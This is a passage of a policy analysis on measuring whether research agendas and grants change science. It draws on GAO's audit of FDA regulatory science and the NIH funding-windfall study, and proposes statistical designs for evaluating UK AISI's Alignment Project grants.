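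Good evidence for this design comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

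The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Rechecking may have mattered most, and it was possible because a second team could put a meter in the same chimney. AI auditors would need tests that are equally easy to repeat, and these exist for only some of the risks governments care about. Joining the clearinghouse would also be optional, and companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to do it. Because the government would oversee the clearinghouse, an administration could try to influence the auditors through the people who assign them.

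## Measuring whether the agenda changed the science

An agency that sets and funds a research agenda still has to find out whether it made a difference. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, examined this at the FDA in 2016. The FDA had spent more than $507 million on regulatory science over five years without setting any measurable goals.

### An audit of 1,279 projects

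In 2012 Congress required the FDA to plan how it would measure its progress in regulatory science. According to GAO's *FDA Needs More Strategic Planning to Guide Its Scientific Initiatives* (2016), the FDA's 2013 plan proposed to list advisory committees and staff training related to its priority areas, which would measure activity rather than progress. Under toxicology, the FDA had called for human and animal models that predict harmful reactions, but it didn't specify how many models, which reactions or by when.

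The FDA also did not know how much it was spending on each priority area. It had no central list of regulatory science projects, so nine centres and offices each compiled their own for GAO, using their own definitions. Together they listed 1,279 projects funded from 2010 to 2014. Funding averaged about $400,000 per project and ranged from $430 to $9.1 million. Most of the offices had never recorded which priority area a project served, and chose one only when GAO asked.

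By this count, toxicology received about $203 million and global product safety about $3 million. This difference is weak evidence that the plan influenced the FDA's spending, because 82 per cent of the toxicology money came from the agency's National Center for Toxicological Research, which would presumably have funded toxicology under any plan. The FDA also gave 80 per cent of all the money to projects led by its own scientists, and awarded almost half without competition, so the agenda can't have redirected many outside researchers.

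FDA officials told GAO that progress was hard to measure because the priority areas were very broad, the science kept changing and others took years to adopt a discovery. All of this is true, but the FDA chose those broad areas itself and could have set narrower goals within them, such as finding out by 2014 how often its standard liver tests had cleared drugs that later injured people.

### What 17 projects achieved

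GAO also looked at what a sample of 17 research projects had achieved. The table gives the FDA's own account of those projects, and a project can appear in several rows.

| Reported achievement | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Shared findings in papers, conferences or workshops | 16 |
| Gave the FDA information it was using or might use | 12 |
| Led the FDA to plan or carry out further work | 9 |
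| Produced a standard, method, tool or training for the FDA's own use | 8 |
| Changed guidance or a regulation, or persuaded officials to drop a proposed change | 5 |
| Changed how the FDA reviews products | 5 |
| Produced a tool or proposed standard for industry | 7 |
| Led companies or other outsiders to change what they did | 6 |

Some of these projects seem to have fully met regulators' needs. For example, FDA research on artificial spinal discs led to a published test guide. Several manufacturers used the guide and, according to the FDA, submitted the results when they applied for approval.

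However, the sample cannot show what a typical project achieved. GAO chose eight projects by taking the best-funded one from each of eight offices. It drew the other nine at random from a list of achievements that the FDA had compiled for its science advisers, so all nine had already succeeded at something. GAO reasonably wanted to cover all the offices and priority areas, but its sample does not support the conclusion that a third of FDA projects change what outsiders do. Even a random sample of 17 would have been too small, because if six projects had led to outside changes, the true share could have been anywhere from about 14 to 62 per cent.

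One of the reported successes also looks doubtful now. The FDA told GAO that its studies of the plastics chemical BPA had helped it and the European Food Safety Authority resolve public safety concerns, but seven years later the European authority drastically cut the intake it considered safe.

GAO recommended that the FDA set measurable goals and track its spending by priority area. The health department agreed to both, but suggested that goals belonged in narrower documents, such as its agreements with industry on fees. Some tracking improved when the toxicology centre began recording priority areas in 2016. The centres for drugs and biological products planned to record them when scientists proposed projects.

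The agency's public reports changed less. A progress report the FDA issued after the audit still relied heavily on examples. In its 2022 report on focus areas, the FDA explained why each area mattered and described some recent research, a format with no obvious place for targets or deadlines. The agency may have set targets in the narrower documents, but readers of the public reports can't tell whether its regulatory science is on schedule.

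### What each kind of evidence misses

The FDA has been more specific about the research it funds at universities through its Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation. The FDA's *CERSI Research Impact Metrics Alternate Text* sorts the measures into four groups, which the agency ranks by their impact on public health. From lowest to highest, they are advancing regulatory science, spreading knowledge, prompting action and informing regulatory decisions. The table compares that list with the evidence an evaluator might want.

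| Evidence | On the FDA's list? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | No | Whether anyone changed what they studied |
| Papers | Yes | Whether the researchers would have written them anyway |
| Citations | Yes | Useful work that officials or companies use without citing |
| Changes in researchers' topics | No | Whether the new work is any good |
| Tools adopted | Yes | Whether the tool measures the right thing |
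| Guidance altered | Yes | Whether anyone follows it and whether it helps |
| Harms avoided | No | Which piece of research deserves the credit |

The bottom group includes alignment with the FDA's own priorities, which a project can show as soon as the agency selects it, before anyone has done any research. The second group includes media coverage. No measure on the list requires an evaluator to ask what the university would have studied without the money, although one, whether a project prompts future research, comes fairly close.

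The FDA's decision to rank a change in labelling or inspection above the adoption of a finding in medical practice is also debatable. The ranking makes sense for an agency that funds research to improve its own decisions, but patients may benefit sooner from a doctor who changes a treatment than from a revised label.

Counting changes to guidance can undervalue research that stops a bad idea. One project in GAO's sample examined whether drug advertisements should include figures on benefits and risks. The health secretary decided not to require them, partly because of the results. GAO counted this as an achievement, but an evaluator who counted only new rules would have given it no credit.

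Tool adoption is harder to fake than a publication count, since people rarely switch to a tool that makes their work harder. The spread of AISI's Inspect software is one example.

Harm is the measure the public cares about, but it is the hardest to use. Defibrillator deaths might fall after the FDA improves a standard, but the cause might be better batteries. For the catastrophes that most worry safety institutes, there may be no events to count. Most people would expect a year to pass without an AI-assisted pandemic whether or not AISI existed.

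Changes in researchers' topics are probably the best early evidence that a young institute's agenda is having an effect. They can appear within a year or two, and an evaluator can measure them by comparing the text of new and old papers, as Myers compared papers with funding calls. But topics change for many reasons, so the evaluator also needs to know what researchers would have studied without the agenda.

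### Using luck as a comparison

Funders tend to give money to promising fields, which might have produced more results anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the NIH's funding rules.

A committee of specialists scores each NIH application and ranks it against others the committee has reviewed. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then combines the rankings from many committees and funds applications in order until its money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so luck largely determines which of them get money.

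Azoulay and colleagues added up this luck for whole research areas, such as cell signalling in cancer in a particular year. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff and assumed that by chance an area should win half of those it had there. Its "windfall" is the difference between what it received and what it should have expected:

windfall = money won near the cutoff − (applications near the cutoff ÷ 2) × average grant

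In their illustration, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million. The expected funding is $5 million per area. Cell signalling receives two grants and tumour physiology receives three, so their windfalls are −$1 million and +$1 million, even though their applications have the same average score.

The design works only if windfalls are due to luck. If they reflected growing excitement about an area, a windfall one year should predict more funding the next, and it did not. Among funded applications near the cutoff, better-ranked ones also did not lead to noticeably more papers or patents.

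Azoulay and colleagues used patents held by companies as their outcome measure. They linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it, then found patents that cited those papers or similar ones. Including similar papers let them check whether public money had merely replaced research that companies would have paid for. If it had, the total number of patents in the area would not have risen.

They estimated that an extra $10 million produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. A simpler comparison that did not rely on windfalls gave 3.2 patents with a much narrower margin of error, but it is easier to doubt because the NIH's reviewers might have favoured areas that were already growing quickly. Public money very probably led to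 more patents, though it is hard to say how many.

About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Earlier researchers had looked for results only within the funded disease, and an evaluator who looked for the benefits of alignment grants only in alignment papers could make the same mistake. The effects were also slow to appear. Only 20 per cent of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had contributed to a patent within ten years.

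The study's design is more useful to a safety institute than its estimate. Azoulay and colleagues left out the NIH's targeted calls, which special committees review, so their result applies to topics that scientists had mostly proposed themselves. Windfalls also arrive after scientists have applied, so the study can't identify those who changed topic in the hope of getting a grant, who are the people a research agenda is supposed to attract.

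### An evaluation of the Alignment Project

AISI could make a similar comparison with its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 teams that wanted to do alignment research and came close to being funded. An evaluator could follow both groups for three years and measure what share of each team's papers deals with alignment.

Before starting, the evaluator should work out how large an effect such a study could find:

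smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula assumes that results vary equally within the two groups. A gap of 0.57 standard deviations is fairly large, since the average funded team would do better than about 72 per cent of the unfunded ones.

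Suppose, as an invented example, that unfunded teams devote 20 per cent of their papers to alignment, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The study could reliably detect a difference if funded teams reached 37 per cent. If the grants raised the share only to 30 per cent, which many funders would be happy with, the study would miss the effect about six times in ten. Taking account of each team's earlier papers would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 0.4 standard deviations, or 12 percentage points, if the shares before and after the grants had a correlation of 0.7.

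Selection on merit is a bigger problem than sample size, because AISI's panel was trying to pick the teams most likely to succeed. If the panel funded the top 60, and its scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of just 0.35 with later results, the funded group would finish about 0.56 standard deviations ahead even if the grants did nothing. That is almost exactly the difference the study can detect.

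The NIH solution, comparing only proposals near the cutoff, needs far more applicants than AISI had. With ten teams on each side of the cutoff, the smallest detectable difference rises to 1.25 standard deviations, and few grants have an effect that large. The evaluator could reduce this to 0.38 by adding the roughly 700 teams that AISI rejected at the first stage, but would then be comparing the winners with teams whose proposals AISI had judged much weaker.

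A better method would be for AISI to fund the proposals that are clearly best and draw lots among those its reviewers can't separate. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass review. If AISI's lottery produced 20 winners and 20 losers in each round, an evaluator could detect a difference of about 0.51 standard deviations after three rounds, without selection bias. AISI has completed only one round so far.

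Some of the 41 unfunded teams will also find money elsewhere. If a grant's true effect is 0.8 standard deviations and half of these teams get an equivalent grant from someone else, the gap between funded and unfunded teams shrinks to 0.4, which the study would detect only about half the time. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren apparently had this problem when they compared scientists on either side of the NIH cutoff. They found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper in five years, and suggested that rejected applicants had switched to other funders.

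The smaller gap is the right figure for a minister deciding whether to pay for another round, because it shows what public money added. But it doesn't show that alignment grants are ineffective. The evaluator should ask all 101 teams about their other funding and publish both comparisons.

Spillovers also make the grants look less effective. UK AISI helped every shortlisted team improve its research plan and its account of how the work would make a difference, so the unfunded teams got some of the same help as the funded ones. AISI's list of questions was public, so people who never applied may have started work on one of them.

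To capture that wider effect, an evaluator would have to compare topics instead of teams. Suppose researchers publish 40 papers a year on AISI's listed topics before the agenda appears and 90 afterwards, while papers on similar topics that AISI left out rise from 40 to 70. The evaluator could then attribute about 20 extra papers a year to the agenda, not 50. Even 20 could be too many, because AISI may have picked topics that were about to grow anyway, and Resolution's $160 million will pay for work on several of them. If some researchers left the omitted topics for the listed ones, the comparison counts their move twice, as a gain for the listed topics and a loss for the omitted ones.

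New vocabulary can also look like new research in any measure based on text. Experts who don't know which teams won grants could read a sample of papers and judge whether the work itself had changed.

AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants are another source of data besides the Alignment Project. AISI received over 300 applications and made 20 awards, after more than 150 outside reviewers had taken part in the assessment. An evaluator with access to the reviewers' scores could pick out the rejected proposals that most resembled the winners. AISI should keep the records from both programmes, with applicants' permission to use them, even if it has no plans for an evaluation, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

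### Have outsiders evaluated any AI institutes?

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of AISI. AISI has published its own account of 2025, which includes praise for colleagues' energy and camaraderie. The praise may well be deserved, but outsiders can't judge from it what difference the institute made.

The nearest case is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, which has had two outside reviews in recent years. EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) recognised excellent work. The review panel also concluded that the institute needed reform to keep its level of funding, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

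Two years later, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that another panel had also found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but had judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Counting papers and prizes would not have revealed this, because an institute can do excellent science without working on the questions its funder cares about.

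The panel's method had weaknesses. It recommended that the institute agree a value-for-money framework with its funder, which suggests that the two had not settled how to measure value when the panel found value lacking. The panel also wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had pressed the institute in July 2025 to move towards defence. An institute can therefore do worse on strategic alignment because ministers have changed their priorities, even if its research is as good as before.

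Evaluators of AI standards have even less evidence to work with, because standards bodies often have no formal way to measure whether anyone adopts their work, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. NIST asked the economist Julia Lane to suggest a method. Lane told GovCIO that asking for standards will produce plenty of them, but "that doesn't mean they'll be adopted". *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) set out an early version of her method, and NIST published the final version as *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). Lane recommends a *theory of change*, in which a standard's developers state its goals and how they expect people to adopt it, then measure what happens and revise the standard.

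This is only a plan for an evaluation, but NIST could try it on its draft guide to uplift studies. Before publishing the final version, it could record which laboratories it expects to follow the guide by 2028, what they would do without it, and how little use would count as failure.
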